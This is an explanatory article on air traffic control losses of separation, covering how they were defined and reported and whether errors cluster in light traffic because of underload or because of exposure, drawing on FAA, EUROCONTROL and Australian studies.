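# Air traffic control errors in light and moderate traffic, and the problem of underload

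## What counts as an operational error, and when is a controller underloaded?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a prescribed distance apart. When two aircraft come closer than that, the event is a loss of separation, and aviation authorities have collected reports of such events since the 1960s. A large share of the reported losses happened while the controller had light or moderate traffic. Controllers may spend most of their hours in quiet conditions, so that most errors happen then even if the risk in any one quiet hour is low. Or people may become less reliable when they have too little to do, which is the idea behind the word *underload*. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who staffs a control room at night or supervises other systems that mostly run themselves, such as AI agents. The answer depends heavily on what investigators counted as an error and as light traffic.

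### Controllers, sectors and separation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control through three main kinds of facility. Tower controllers keep aircraft apart on the airport surface and guide them as they take off and land. Approach controllers work in radar rooms called TRACONs (Terminal Radar Approach Control facilities) and handle aircraft within about 40 miles of an airport. En route controllers work in large centres and handle the traffic in between, generally above 17,000 feet. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) lists 21 centres in the continental United States, 28 TRACONs and 513 towers.

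A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team manages. The controller watches a radar display that tags each aircraft with its call sign, altitude and speed, talks to the pilots by radio, and hands each aircraft over to the next sector as it leaves. A position is one job within a sector. One person may do every job, or one may talk to pilots while a colleague takes the hand-offs or coordinates with neighbouring sectors. When traffic thins out, supervisors can combine sectors or positions under a single controller.

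The controllers' handbook sets the minimum distances between aircraft. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, en route controllers must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart below 60,000 feet, although 3 miles is enough in some designated airspace up to 23,000 feet. Three miles is also usual around airports, with more behind a heavy aircraft because of its wake. The vertical minimum, in the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*, is 1,000 feet up to 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that. Separation fails only when both distances fall short at the same moment, so two airliners may cross directly over each other with 1,000 feet between them.

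Controllers used to have to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Authorities halved that minimum over the North Atlantic in March 1997 and over the domestic United States in January 2005, according to *Impact of the reduced vertical separation minimum on the domestic United States* (2009). The older minimum still applies when one of the aircraft lacks approval for the reduced one, under the FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*. The FAA's page *Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (DRVSM)* reported that operational errors in the domestic airspace fell by 28 per cent after the change. Controllers had gained six extra flight levels over which to spread the traffic, which should reduce conflicts. But two aircraft 1,500 feet apart at 35,000 feet also no longer counted as an error, so part of the fall may come from the change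 in definition. The same problem affects any comparison of error counts from before and after 2005.

### From "system error" to "airborne loss of separation"

*Operational error* was for decades the FAA's term for a loss of separation that it attributed to air traffic control. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) formally defines it as a violation of the separation minima that results from an element within the air traffic system, such as a controller or a facility procedure. The definition also covers an aircraft that comes too close to terrain or an obstacle, and one that lands on a closed runway after a controller cleared it to. If the pilot caused the violation, the FAA recorded a pilot deviation. If an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without approval but stayed far enough from everything else, that was an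 operational *deviation*. Researchers have sometimes analysed operational errors and deviations together. David Schroeder and Lendell Nye did so in their study of en route reports from 1985 to 1988, published in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database* (Rodgers, 1993), so a few of their cases involved only one aircraft.

The FAA has changed its terms several times. In the 1960s it used "system error". The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Quality Assurance Program (QAP)* (2012) uses "loss of standard separation", and calls any case in which the aircraft kept less than 66 per cent of the required distance a Risk Analysis Event. The FAA later dropped that label too. Its *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Occurrence Reporting* (2022) requires staff to file a Mandatory Occurrence Report for any suspected "airborne loss of separation", and its list of definitions does not include operational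 error. A near mid-air collision is a separate and much rarer event, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a collision hazard.

The latest change affected more than terminology. The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Quality Assurance* (2021) explains that compliance with the separation minima had proved a poor measure of risk, since operations that broke no rule had sometimes introduced risk. Software now selects encounters for review whether or not anyone broke a minimum. This may well be better safety management, but it makes recent American figures hard to compare with older ones. The term "operational error" survives mostly because the large American data sets date from the years when the FAA counted such errors.

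### How an error reached the files

The FAA set up a formal programme for investigating errors in 1965. At that time an error became known only if a pilot, a supervisor, another controller or the responsible controller reported it, and Schroeder and colleagues note that this left people speculating about how many errors occurred and how serious they were. A loss of separation went unrecorded if nobody noticed it, or if the only person who noticed it kept quiet. This is a problem for studying light traffic, because a controller working alone at a quiet hour has the fewest witnesses.

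On 9 January 1976 the FAA switched on conflict alert, which warns the controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation, at its 20 en route centres for aircraft above 18,000 feet. It extended the system to all en route airspace in December 1978. Conflict alert did not report controllers' errors to managers. Software that controllers nicknamed the "snitch patch", which Schroeder and Nye date to 1984, did. It set off an alarm for the area manager whenever radar showed two tracked aircraft closer than the separation minimum. The manager then worked out who was responsible, so an en route controller could no longer keep a recorded loss of separation private.

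Towers and TRACONs had no automatic detection for another two decades or so. The DOT Office of Inspector General repeatedly complained that nearly 300 of these facilities relied entirely on controllers to report their own errors, and it found managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth TRACON deliberately disguising errors. A 2009 audit by the office described 39 errors filed as pilot deviations and 23 filed as "non-events". Automatic detection eventually reached the terminals, but in 2013 FAA staff investigated only alerts in which the aircraft had kept less than 70 per cent of the required distance.

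Total reported errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010, and the FAA credited the rise mostly to better reporting. The auditors were not fully persuaded, because errors also rose, from 353 to 489, at the en route centres, where detection software had been running for years. They used the en route count as a check on the others. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that had been legal until the FAA's safety oversight office withdrew a waiver. The following year officials removed 157 runway events at Charlotte from the error count.

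So en route error counts are more reliable than tower or approach counts, but the details recorded for each error are less reliable than the counts. Radar can establish that two aircraft came within 4 miles of each other, but a person still had to record on a form how busy the controller was and what went wrong. In the late 1980s facilities did not have to complete a final report for every error they classed as minor, and Schroeder and Nye could use only the reports with the workload entries filled in. The form also changed over the years. Some researchers have used NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose reports are voluntary, so it has all the gaps of the old system of human reporting.

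### Most errors are not near collisions

An FAA analysis from 1988, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, found that the aircraft were at least 5,000 feet apart in the vast majority of air traffic control errors. The errors people usually picture are unusual events like the one near New York in January 2011, when an airliner and two military aircraft came within a mile of each other.

The FAA has graded the severity of operational errors in several ways. From 2001 investigators scored each error out of 100 on the vertical and horizontal distances, the flight paths, the closing speed and the level of control, and sorted the scores into categories A (high) to D (low). By August 2008 the FAA had moved to a simpler scheme based only on the proportion of the required separation that the aircraft kept. It also created a new class, the proximity event, for cases in which the aircraft kept 90 per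 cent or more in either dimension, and it did not count these as operational errors.

Darby (2012), in *Four Degrees of Separation*, summarises a study in which Larry Bailey of the FAA applied these classes to 1,293 en route errors from May 2001 to May 2003. Darby gives the low-risk and high-risk shares directly. The other two can be calculated from the rates at which losses of separation stopped before reaching the next class.

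| Class | Share of required separation kept | Share of en route errors, 2001–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity event | 90% or more | about 26% |
| C, low risk | 75% to under 90% | 56% |
| B, moderate risk | 34% to under 75% | about 17% |
| A, high risk | under 34% | 1% (15 errors) |

For two aircraft at cruising height, category A means they are both less than about 1.7 miles apart horizontally and less than 340 feet apart vertically. The table also explains a complaint from around 2008 about the FAA's new reporting scheme. According to AVweb's *New FAA Midair Incident Reporting Standards Implemented*, the scheme removed 25 per cent of reportable events. Bryan Zilonis, a controllers' union official who had helped design the old system, said the change would make the FAA "look like geniuses" for having done nothing.

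A mild grade does not always mean a mild lapse, though. Facility officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that two aircraft on converging paths might be saved only by their onboard collision-avoidance equipment, yet keep more than 66 per cent of their separation and so not be classed as high-risk. The controller in such a case may have missed the conflict completely. Grades also do little to distinguish errors made in busy traffic from those made in quiet traffic. In a second study in the same volume, Rodgers and Nye found no significant link between the severity of en route errors from 1988 to 1991 and either the number of aircraft or the complexity of the traffic.

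### Three ways to say how busy a controller was

The simplest measure is the number of aircraft the controller was handling when the error occurred. On the FAA form, this meant aircraft the controller had identified on radar or was in radio contact with.

The form also had a complexity rating. After the error, a quality assurance specialist scored the overall difficulty of the controller's task from 1 ("easy") to 5 ("complex"), considering weather, the mix of traffic, the room available for turning aircraft and the amount of coordination required. The rating is one person's judgement in hindsight, and the form and its printed instructions described the ends of the scale in different words.

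The number of aircraft a controller is handling agrees only loosely with the rated complexity of the traffic. Schroeder and Nye found a correlation of .61 across 2,042 reports, so the count accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the ratings. Controllers were handling 4 aircraft on average when errors occurred in "easy" conditions and 14 in "complex" ones, but the counts ranged from 1 to 13 for "easy" and from 5 to 40 for "complex". At the Los Angeles centre, 53 per cent of errors happened with six aircraft or fewer, but investigators there rated 46 per cent of errors as above average in complexity. Schroeder and Nye could not tell whether such gaps reflected real differences between sectors or different rating habits among investigators.

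Neither number measures the controller's workload, the mental effort that the task demanded of that person at that time. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an expert panel's review of human factors in air traffic control, distinguishes the load that traffic imposes from the effort the controller experiences, because controllers adjust how they work. A French study from 1971 found that they handled an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft, and they can also drop minor tasks or ask a colleague to take one over. The same ten aircraft may therefore take one controller more effort than another. Attempts to judge effort by watching controllers have had little success. When researchers rated how busy controllers looked at 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York, the ratings followed peak traffic counts, but a controller thinking through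 a difficult crossing may look idle.

In older papers, "errors under low workload" nearly always means errors that happened with a low aircraft count or a low complexity rating. Neither entry on the form measured how hard the controller was working.

Underload is task demand so low that a person's performance suffers. A controller with three aircraft is lightly loaded, but is underloaded only if having so little to do makes them worse at the job. The number of aircraft alone doesn't determine whether a controller is underloaded, since investigators rated some situations with three aircraft as harder than average. The National Research Council called underload "equally pernicious" to overload and noted that researchers had neglected it.

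The vigilance decrement is the decline in how often and how quickly people detect rare signals the longer they are on watch. Complacency is checking an automated system or a routine situation less often than its reliability warrants. A controller can be complacent from the start of a watch, already sure that nothing will happen. Error reports would rarely have captured either one. Schroeder and colleagues found several studies that traced errors to problems of perception and vigilance, but the reporting form held too little information about these causes for anyone to examine them in depth.

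## At what traffic levels do controllers lose separation?

Most of the errors in the FAA's older files happened when the controller was handling a moderate number of aircraft or fewer. At the en route centres in the late 1980s, controllers were handling an average of nine aircraft when an error happened. In the American studies from the 1960s onwards, a minority of errors happened in heavy traffic, and a Canadian study found much the same. These counts don't correct for the hours controllers spent at each traffic level.

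### The first counts, 1965 to 1980

A. M. Kershner's 1968 report examined errors from 1965 and 1966, the first two years of the FAA's formal reporting programme, in relation to the controller's age, workload and time on shift. In 1977 G. C. Kinney, J. Spahn and R. A. Amato of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the FAA, published a broader study of how controllers and supervisors did their jobs. According to Schroeder and colleagues, Spahn found a higher percentage of errors in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic from 1974 to 1976.

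David Schroeder combined the separate studies in 1982, with figures for eleven of the years between 1965 and 1980. Over that period, the share of errors that occurred in light traffic rose gradually and the share in heavy traffic fell.

This trend is hard to interpret because investigators decided for themselves whether traffic was light, moderate or heavy. Schroeder and colleagues saw little assurance that investigators used the same criteria within or between facilities. An investigator in 1980, used to busier skies, might have called eight aircraft "light" traffic when a colleague in 1965 would not have. Conflict alert may also have changed which errors were noticed, but it was introduced only in 1976, after most of the period had passed.

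In Spahn's data, investigators rated the complexity of the traffic as well as its amount, and the higher percentages of errors fell in the moderate and heavy complexity categories. So some controllers with few aircraft were probably handling complex traffic. Many summaries also combine light and moderate traffic and compare the total with heavy traffic. Two of the three categories will usually contain most of the errors, regardless of how traffic affects errors.

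Stager and Hameluck reported in 1990 that errors in Canada were more common under low and moderate workload than under high workload. Endsley and Rodgers cite that study and American ones as evidence of this pattern in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (1997). Stager and Hameluck wanted investigators to examine the conditions a controller faced at the time of the error, and they listed fatigue, distraction, attitudes, excessive workload and procedural knowledge, but not too little work.

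### En route errors from 1985 to 1988

Schroeder and Nye's study gives the fullest account of traffic at the time of errors. It covers 2,048 cases in which the report named at least one fault by a controller. The table gives the national shares and, below each, the lowest and highest figures among 22 centres.

| Measure | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated complexity | Below average: 25% | Average: 39% | Above average: 36% |
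| Range across centres | 15–36% | 21–55% | 21–53% |
| Aircraft the controller was handling | 1–6: 31% | 7–11: 45% | 12 or more: 24% |
| Range across centres | 14–53% | 12–67% | 7–65% |

Schroeder and Nye emphasised that 64 per cent of errors happened under average or below-average complexity, but 75 per cent happened under average or above-average complexity. Complexity was above average in 36 per cent of errors and below average in 25 per cent. If investigators used "average" in its ordinary sense, errors were somewhat more common when traffic was harder than usual than when it was easier. The aircraft counts lean slightly the other way, with more errors at six aircraft or fewer than at twelve or more.

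Errors in very quiet conditions were uncommon by either measure. Investigators rated the traffic "easy" in about 7 per cent of cases. Only 11 of the 2,048 cases involved a single aircraft, and most of those were operational deviations. That number is low partly because a loss of separation requires at least two aircraft. Still, the usual "light traffic" error in these files involved four, five or six aircraft, and the controller rarely had almost nothing to do.

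Errors continued to shift towards lighter traffic during the four years. The share that occurred in "easy" conditions rose from 4.8 per cent in 1985 to 10.7 per cent in 1988, and the average number of aircraft fell from 9.6 to 8.7, although the centres' total traffic grew from 32.3 million to 35.9 million operations. Schroeder and Nye did not explain this, but staffing is one possibility. The FAA had lost 11,500 controllers in the strike of August 1981, and as it replaced them the centres may have been able to open more sectors and give each controller fewer aircraft.

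The differences between centres were large. In Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle, more than 40 per cent of errors happened with six aircraft or fewer. At Salt Lake City and Anchorage, more than half happened with twelve or more, though those two centres had only 63 cases between them. A national figure such as "31 per cent at six aircraft or fewer" is therefore a poor guide to what to expect at any one centre.

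Total traffic over the year was a much better predictor of how many errors a centre had. Schroeder and Nye accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation between centres using the number of operations, the proportion of fully qualified controllers and the average complexity rating at the time of errors. The number of operations had by far the largest weight, and centres with a higher proportion of fully qualified controllers had fewer errors. Busy centres therefore had more errors, although most of the errors did not happen at busy moments.

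### What went wrong at low and high counts

The reporting form had boxes for five kinds of fault. "Data posting" covered computer entries and the paper strips on which controllers tracked each flight. "Radar display" covered misidentified aircraft and misuse of the information on the screen, "communication" covered radio exchanges with pilots, and "coordination" covered dealings with other controllers. The fifth box was for a poor briefing when one controller took over from another. Investigators could tick more than one.

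To account for differences between centres, Schroeder and Nye compared each aircraft count with the average for that centre. The lowest group contains counts at least one standard deviation below that average, which at a typical centre means about five aircraft or fewer.

| Aircraft count, relative to the centre's average | Cases | Coordination | Radar display | Communication | Data posting | Relief briefing |
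|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 standard deviation below | 290 | 42% | 49% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Within 1 standard deviation | 1,438 | 27% | 58% | 30% | 19% | 4% |
| 1 to 2 standard deviations above | 231 | 25% | 57% | 29% | 30% | 6% |
| 2 or more standard deviations above | 89 | 37% | 56% | 29% | 37% | 10% |

Data posting faults increased most clearly with traffic, as one would expect of clerical work that piles up. Communication faults hardly changed, and coordination faults were most common in the lightest and heaviest traffic.

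The group with the lowest traffic counts had fewer radar-display faults, though one might expect more if controllers in quiet traffic stopped watching the screen properly. This is weak evidence against such lapses, for two reasons. Investigators who ticked coordination were less likely to tick radar display, so the rise in coordination faults and the fall in radar-display faults are not independent. The sample also includes operational deviations, which are coordination failures almost by definition, so some of the extra coordination faults at low counts may be deviations.

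The radar-display box was also too broad to show whether a controller had stopped looking. Investigators ticked it in 59 per cent of the later set of errors that Rodgers and Nye studied. Its largest subcategory, "other" misuse of displayed data, covered 37 per cent of all errors. That subcategory could include both a controller who never looked at the two aircraft and one who looked but misjudged their speeds. Schroeder and Nye described the links between load and cause as small and mostly confined to the extremes.

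### Traffic and the severity of the error

Rodgers and Nye found no link between workload and severity in the 1,053 en route errors they studied, though they had expected the more severe errors to happen under heavy workload. They graded severity on an FAA scale that gave more points the closer the aircraft came to each other. Below 29,000 feet, for example, an error was at least "moderate" if two aircraft came within 3 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. A "major" error meant less than half a mile horizontally and less than 500 feet vertically.

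Controllers were handling 8.35 aircraft on average in the minor errors and 8.50 in the moderate ones, a difference well within chance. Errors reached moderate severity in 27 per cent of cases in "easy" traffic, 31 per cent in "complex" traffic and 30 per cent overall. The 15 major errors looked much like the rest. Controllers were handling 8.5 aircraft on average, with a range from 2 to 15, and investigators rated the complexity below average in five cases, average in four and above average in six.

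Errors were less often moderately severe when the controller knew they were developing. Controllers knew in only 267 cases, about a quarter of the total, and 21 per cent of those became moderately severe, compared with about a third of the remaining errors. Errors in which every aircraft was in level flight were also more often moderately severe (43 per cent of 86 cases) than errors with climbing or descending aircraft. Rodgers and Nye thought that controllers might pay less attention to aircraft in level flight, but they had too few cases to test the difference.

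At some centres, but not all, controllers with few aircraft were often unaware that errors were developing, as one would expect from underload. At Chicago, controllers in the 31 moderately severe errors were handling fewer than eight aircraft on average, and none was aware that the error was developing. At Boston they were handling fewer than six and were aware in 11 per cent of cases. These two centres produced 17 per cent of all moderately severe errors. Controllers at New York and Oakland also had low counts but were aware more often than average. Rodgers and Nye could not separate the effect of load from the effects of airspace design, local procedures, workstations or poor technique.

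### Aircraft counts from 1999 to 2003

A 2005 MITRE study by Lowry, MacWilliams, Still and Walker tested common beliefs about traffic and errors against the FAA's database for 1999 to 2003. Schroeder and colleagues report that the controller had only two aircraft in 1 per cent of en route errors, 4 per cent of approach-control errors and 7 per cent of tower errors. The controller had seven or eight aircraft in 21 per cent of en route errors, a share that Schroeder and colleagues found had stayed fairly constant over the years. At approach facilities and towers, slightly more than half of the errors occurred with four to six aircraft.

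This agrees well with the 1980s data, and it rests on a count of aircraft rather than anyone's opinion of how hard the traffic was. It is also evidence against the simple idea that errors cluster when screens are nearly empty. But four to six aircraft could be a light load in one place and a full one in another, and the study doesn't specify which.

Sector size matters too. Lowry and colleagues found that the smaller half of en route sectors handled 52 per cent of the traffic but had 64 per cent of the errors. With the same number of aircraft, a controller in a smaller sector has less room and less time to turn them, and the aircraft count does not reflect this.

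### How far to trust the ratings

Endsley and Rodgers criticized the workload ratings behind the older studies because the scale had no clear definition and investigators typically had little or no training in what to consider. Investigators also had no way to watch the traffic as the controller had seen it until the early 1990s, when the FAA developed SATORI, a system that replays the recorded radar picture together with the voice tapes.

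Investigators knew that an error had happened, which may also have influenced the score. They could have decided that the traffic must have been difficult, or that the controller had no excuse, and the data don't show which tendency was stronger.

"Average" may also have meant different things at different centres, since investigators probably judged traffic against what they were used to. At San Juan, for example, nearly half of the errors happened with twelve or more aircraft, twice the national share, yet investigators there gave below-average ratings more often than at any other centre. San Juan may have had simple traffic flows, or its staff may have been used to high numbers.

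The aircraft count is more reliable, but it isn't exact. Schroeder and Nye were unsure whether facilities consistently recorded the number of aircraft at the moment separation was lost or the number over some period around it. If traffic was changing quickly, the two could differ by several aircraft.

Endsley and Rodgers used SATORI to replay 14 errors from the Atlanta centre to 20 controllers who worked the same areas, stopping each replay two minutes before the error and again when it happened. The controllers reported higher workload at the second stop. They knew the job and had just watched the traffic, which strengthens their ratings, but they did not have to talk to the pilots or solve the problem. Also, 14 errors from one centre can't establish how busy controllers generally are.

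### Recent European and Australian incidents

Newer incident analyses seem at first to reverse the old pattern. *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* (Blajev, 2025), written for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, covers 291 of the most serious incidents of 2024, drawn from 33 national and regional air traffic service providers. Of these, 97 were en route losses of separation. Workload was recorded for only 25 of the 97: 16 involved high workload or overload, 4 underload and 3 medium workload, and 2 came just after a traffic peak.

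Among the cases with a recorded workload, high load was four times as common as underload. But 72 of the 97 cases have no recorded workload, and they are probably not a random sample. Under the old American system, an investigator had to choose a rating for every error with a full report. The European entries come from investigation reports and workshops with the providers, where people are likely to mention workload when it was unusual, but not on an ordinary afternoon with eight aircraft. The data therefore show only that at least 16 per cent of these incidents involved high workload and at least 4 per cent involved underload.

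Two of the four underload incidents got past every safeguard, so only chance prevented a collision. But 17 of the 18 en route incidents that went that far involved aircraft entering restricted airspace, and the other involved an aircraft without a working transponder. At least one of the two underload incidents must therefore have been an airspace infringement, a type of event that often got past every safeguard whatever the workload.

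The most common cause of the en route incidents was what Blajev calls a blind spot, in which the controller clears one aircraft and overlooks another nearby. Reports mentioned high workload in 13 of these 50 incidents. More than half of the 50 followed a routine instruction to put an aircraft at the level it needed for the next sector or had requested in its flight plan. This is consistent with controllers overlooking traffic during ordinary work, but it doesn't show that they had little to do.

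For the airspace around airports, Blajev found high workload mentioned in the reports of 12 of 147 incidents (8 per cent) but gives no figure for underload, so the two can't be compared.

The Australian data have the same gap. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of separation between aircraft in Australian airspace* (2013) analyses 531 losses of separation between January 2008 and June 2012, and identifies a controller's action as a contributing factor in 292 of them. Information about the conditions the controller faced was available for only 82. High workload was the most frequent condition, in 41 cases, followed by distraction in 16. The published list also includes fatigue, in eight cases, but not low workload.

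So high workload was present in half of the Australian cases with known conditions, or in 14 per cent of all cases involving a controller's action. The first figure is probably too high, for the same reason as in Europe. The second is probably too low, because most of the incidents had no formal investigation and the ATSB warns that its totals understate how often such conditions were present. High workload didn't always mean many aircraft, since it sometimes came from combined sectors, supervising a trainee or flights diverting around weather.

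Australian investigators cited low workload in the case of a controller who fell asleep during a night shift. Australian Aviation's *Air traffic controller slept across 2 chairs on duty, probe finds* quotes the ATSB's chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, who listed the time of day, "the very low workload in their sector", a run of consecutive night shifts and the controller's decision to lie down. No aircraft were in the airspace and none were due until after the shift ended, so there was no separation to lose, and an episode like this does not enter the error counts.

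## Is the excess of errors in light traffic real or a result of exposure?

Controllers had six aircraft or fewer in 31 per cent of the en route errors of the late 1980s. That figure doesn't show whether six aircraft is a safe number, because it leaves out how much time controllers spent with six or fewer. Suppose a centre had 60 errors at four aircraft and 40 at ten, and its sectors spent 90,000 hours with four aircraft and 10,000 with ten. It had one error per 1,500 hours at four aircraft and one per 250 hours at ten, so an hour at ten was six times as risky, even though most of the errors happened at four.

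Exposure is the time, flights or pairs of aircraft over which an error could have happened. Ignoring it can make a traffic level look safer or more dangerous than it is. Only 1 per cent of en route errors from 1999 to 2003 happened when the controller had two aircraft, but that would be a high rate if sectors almost never held just two.

For decades researchers couldn't divide errors by exposure, because error reports recorded the traffic only when something went wrong. By the 2000s, the centres' computers had logged enough ordinary traffic to make this possible.

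### Errors per hour at each traffic level

Murphy (2007), in *NextGen and Safety*, compared en route errors from fiscal years 2002 to 2005 with the time that sectors spent handling each number of aircraft. Dan Murphy of the FAA and Gerald Shapiro of the CNA Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that time from the computer logs, counting the aircraft in a sector at any moment, whether or not an error followed.

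Errors were most frequent when controllers had 8 to 10 aircraft. Sectors most often held 4, and rarely more than 10. If every hour had carried the same risk, errors would also have been most frequent at 4. Murphy and Shapiro divided the errors by the hours and fitted a curve to the result:

errors per million sector-hours = 2.63 × n^2.43

Here n is the number of aircraft, and a sector-hour is one sector open for one hour. The curve fits the observed rates closely (R² = .989).

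This explains why the old files contain so many errors in moderate traffic. Each extra aircraft makes an hour riskier, but above four aircraft, busier hours are also less common. Errors peak at about nine aircraft, where the rising risk per hour and the falling number of hours balance. The average at the time of en route errors in the late 1980s was also about nine.

Murphy's talk, subtitled "A Case for Automation", argued that controllers needed tools to reduce their workload, so a steep curve suited his argument. He did acknowledge that not everyone accepted the link between traffic and errors, and called the rival view the "post-peak" or "light traffic" hypothesis.

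The steepness also varied by centre. Murphy fitted separate curves for five centres, using data from before each had a conflict probe, a planning tool that predicts conflicts many minutes ahead. The error rate rose faster than the square of the traffic at all five, with exponents ranging from 2.4 at Chicago to 4.0 at Kansas City.

### Dividing by hours, by aircraft or by pairs

The curve predicts 2.63 × n^2.43 errors per million sector-hours, where n is the number of aircraft. That gives about 76 errors at four aircraft, or one in about 13,000 hours, and about 704 at ten aircraft, or one in about 1,400 hours. An hour with ten aircraft was therefore about nine times as likely to include an error as an hour with four.

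But a sector with ten aircraft has more aircraft that could be involved in an error. Dividing by the number of aircraft gives 19 errors per million aircraft-hours with four aircraft and 70 with ten, so the ninefold difference falls to less than fourfold.

A loss of separation takes two aircraft, though, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. A sector with n aircraft contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 at four aircraft and 45 at ten. Dividing by pairs gives 12.7 errors per million pair-hours at four aircraft and 15.6 at ten, which reduces the difference to 23 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of aircraft.

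| Aircraft in sector | Errors per million sector-hours | Per million aircraft-hours | Per million pair-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 76 | 19 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 204 | 34 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 704 | 70 | 15.6 |
| 15 | 1,884 | 126 | 17.9 |

The columns are useful for different purposes. A supervisor who wants to know which hours of the day will produce errors needs the rate per sector-hour. The rate per aircraft-hour is closer to what matters to a passenger, the chance that their own flight will be involved. The rate per pair-hour comes closest to measuring how well the controller is doing, because it allows for the number of chances to make a mistake.

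Light traffic is much safer by the first two measures but only slightly safer by the third. Controllers with ten aircraft did almost as well on each pair as controllers with four, though they had far less time to think about each one. The curve could mean either that controllers adapt so well that the load hardly affects them within this range, or that controllers with four aircraft waste much of their spare time, as the underload hypothesis would predict.

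Pairs are also a crude measure of opportunity for error, because most pairs of aircraft in a sector are at different altitudes or on routes that don't cross, and never come near each other. A better denominator would be the number of pairs that would have lost separation if the controller had done nothing, but Murphy and Shapiro didn't have that number. Their national curve also pools hundreds of sectors. If the sectors that often hold ten aircraft also have more crossing routes, some of the rise comes from the routes rather than the number of aircraft.

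The last column is slightly higher at two aircraft than at four because of the formula, so the difference is not evidence of underload. With an exponent of 2.43, dividing by the number of pairs always gives the lowest value between three and four aircraft, regardless of what happened in the quietest sectors.

### Busy days and quiet days

*Impacts of Reporting Rules and Facility Consolidation on Recorded Operational Errors* (2013), by Michael Seelhorst and Mark Hansen of the University of California, Berkeley, compares whole days at 16 large approach facilities from October 2004 to June 2009. The data cover 27,710 facility-days and 1,798 errors, or about one error a day across all 16 facilities.

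They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, and assumed that the expected number of errors on a day is proportional to traffic raised to the power b, with adjustments for weather, season and reporting rules. If b is 1, the risk per flight is the same on quiet and busy days. If b is below 1, flights are riskier on quiet days, as one would expect if underload were a powerful cause of errors. If b is 2, doubling the traffic quadruples the expected errors.

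Seelhorst and Hansen first estimated b at 1.31 for all errors and 1.48 for the two most severe classes. This was lower than they expected, and they suspected that the very large facilities were distorting the result. If two identical facilities, each with errors proportional to the square of its traffic, are moved into one building, the combined facility has twice the traffic of either but only twice the errors, where the square law would predict four times as many. Four of the 16 facilities (Southern California, Northern California, New York and Potomac) had been consolidated in this way. When Seelhorst and Hansen allowed for these four separately, b rose to between 1.95 and 2.04, depending on which errors they included.

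Seelhorst and Hansen's companion paper, *Temporal Analysis of Operational Errors at Air Traffic Control Facilities*, adds the en route centres, where the exponent b was between 2.53 and 2.62, so doubling the traffic produces about six times as many errors. Murphy got a similar result from yearly totals for each centre. His rate of serious errors per aircraft handled rose with traffic to the power 1.48, which means the number of serious errors rose with traffic to the power 2.48.

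It makes sense that daily totals and moment-by-moment counts would agree. Murphy explained this with Little's law, a result from queueing theory in which the average number of aircraft in a sector equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time each one stays. If 40 aircraft an hour enter a sector and each takes 12 minutes to cross it, the sector holds eight on average. If 80 an hour enter, it holds 16, unless a supervisor splits the sector. Logs from the Miami centre showed that sectors spent more time at high counts when total traffic was higher. Murphy concluded that 27 per cent more traffic could mean 60 per cent more errors. That forecast assumes that errors rise with roughly the square of traffic, but his fitted curve would give 79 per cent.

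None of these exponents is close to 1, but there are reasons to treat them with caution. Seelhorst and Hansen pooled all the facilities, so b reflects differences between busy and quiet facilities as well as between busy and quiet days at the same facility. Allowing for just four facilities raised the estimate from 1.3 to 2, which shows how much it depends on differences between facilities. The exponent could be high even if quiet days at each facility were no safer per flight than busy ones. The model's fit also varied. It described the most severe classes of error adequately at 11 of the 16 approach facilities, but all errors together at only one. Among the en route centres, it was adequate at 11 of 21.

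Unreported errors may also distort the results for the approach facilities, which had no automatic detection. Auditors spent 45 days at the New York facility in 2005 and found many unreported errors. In the regression, errors were recorded during the audit at about 46 times the rate that traffic and weather would otherwise predict. If controllers are more likely to leave errors unreported at quiet facilities or on quiet days, the exponent for approach control is too high. Underreporting can't fully explain the high exponent, though, because the exponent was even higher at the en route centres, where software detected the errors.

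Seelhorst and Hansen also examined whether traffic affects the severity of errors. They sorted the errors into proximity events, low-risk errors, and moderate- or high-risk errors, and found no significant effect of daily traffic on severity at either kind of facility. This matches Rodgers and Nye's result for 1988 to 1991. Severity matters because error rates alone don't directly measure the risk to safety, as Bailey (2012) points out in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*. If errors in light traffic were much more dangerous, a low error rate could still mean a high risk, but so far there is no sign that they are.

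One result in the severity analysis gives some support to the underload explanation. At approach facilities, poor weather brought more errors, but those errors were less likely to be severe. Seelhorst and Hansen suggested that controllers may be more alert in bad weather. If so, an easy day might make a controller slower to notice an error developing. But they measured weather, not alertness, and the evidence from the en route centres was weaker. Severe errors were more likely there on warmer days, which they took as a sign of good weather, but rain and fog did not significantly change the odds of a severe error.

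### Errors compared with ordinary traffic

Another way to correct for exposure is to compare errors with routine traffic, as epidemiologists compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Elaine Pfleiderer and Carol Manning of the FAA did this for the Indianapolis centre in *Prediction and Classification of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics* (2007). They took 120 errors from 2001 to 2003 and looked at the five minutes around each one. They then found 109 routine samples from the same sectors, at the same time on the same day of the week, and tested which features of the traffic distinguished the two groups.

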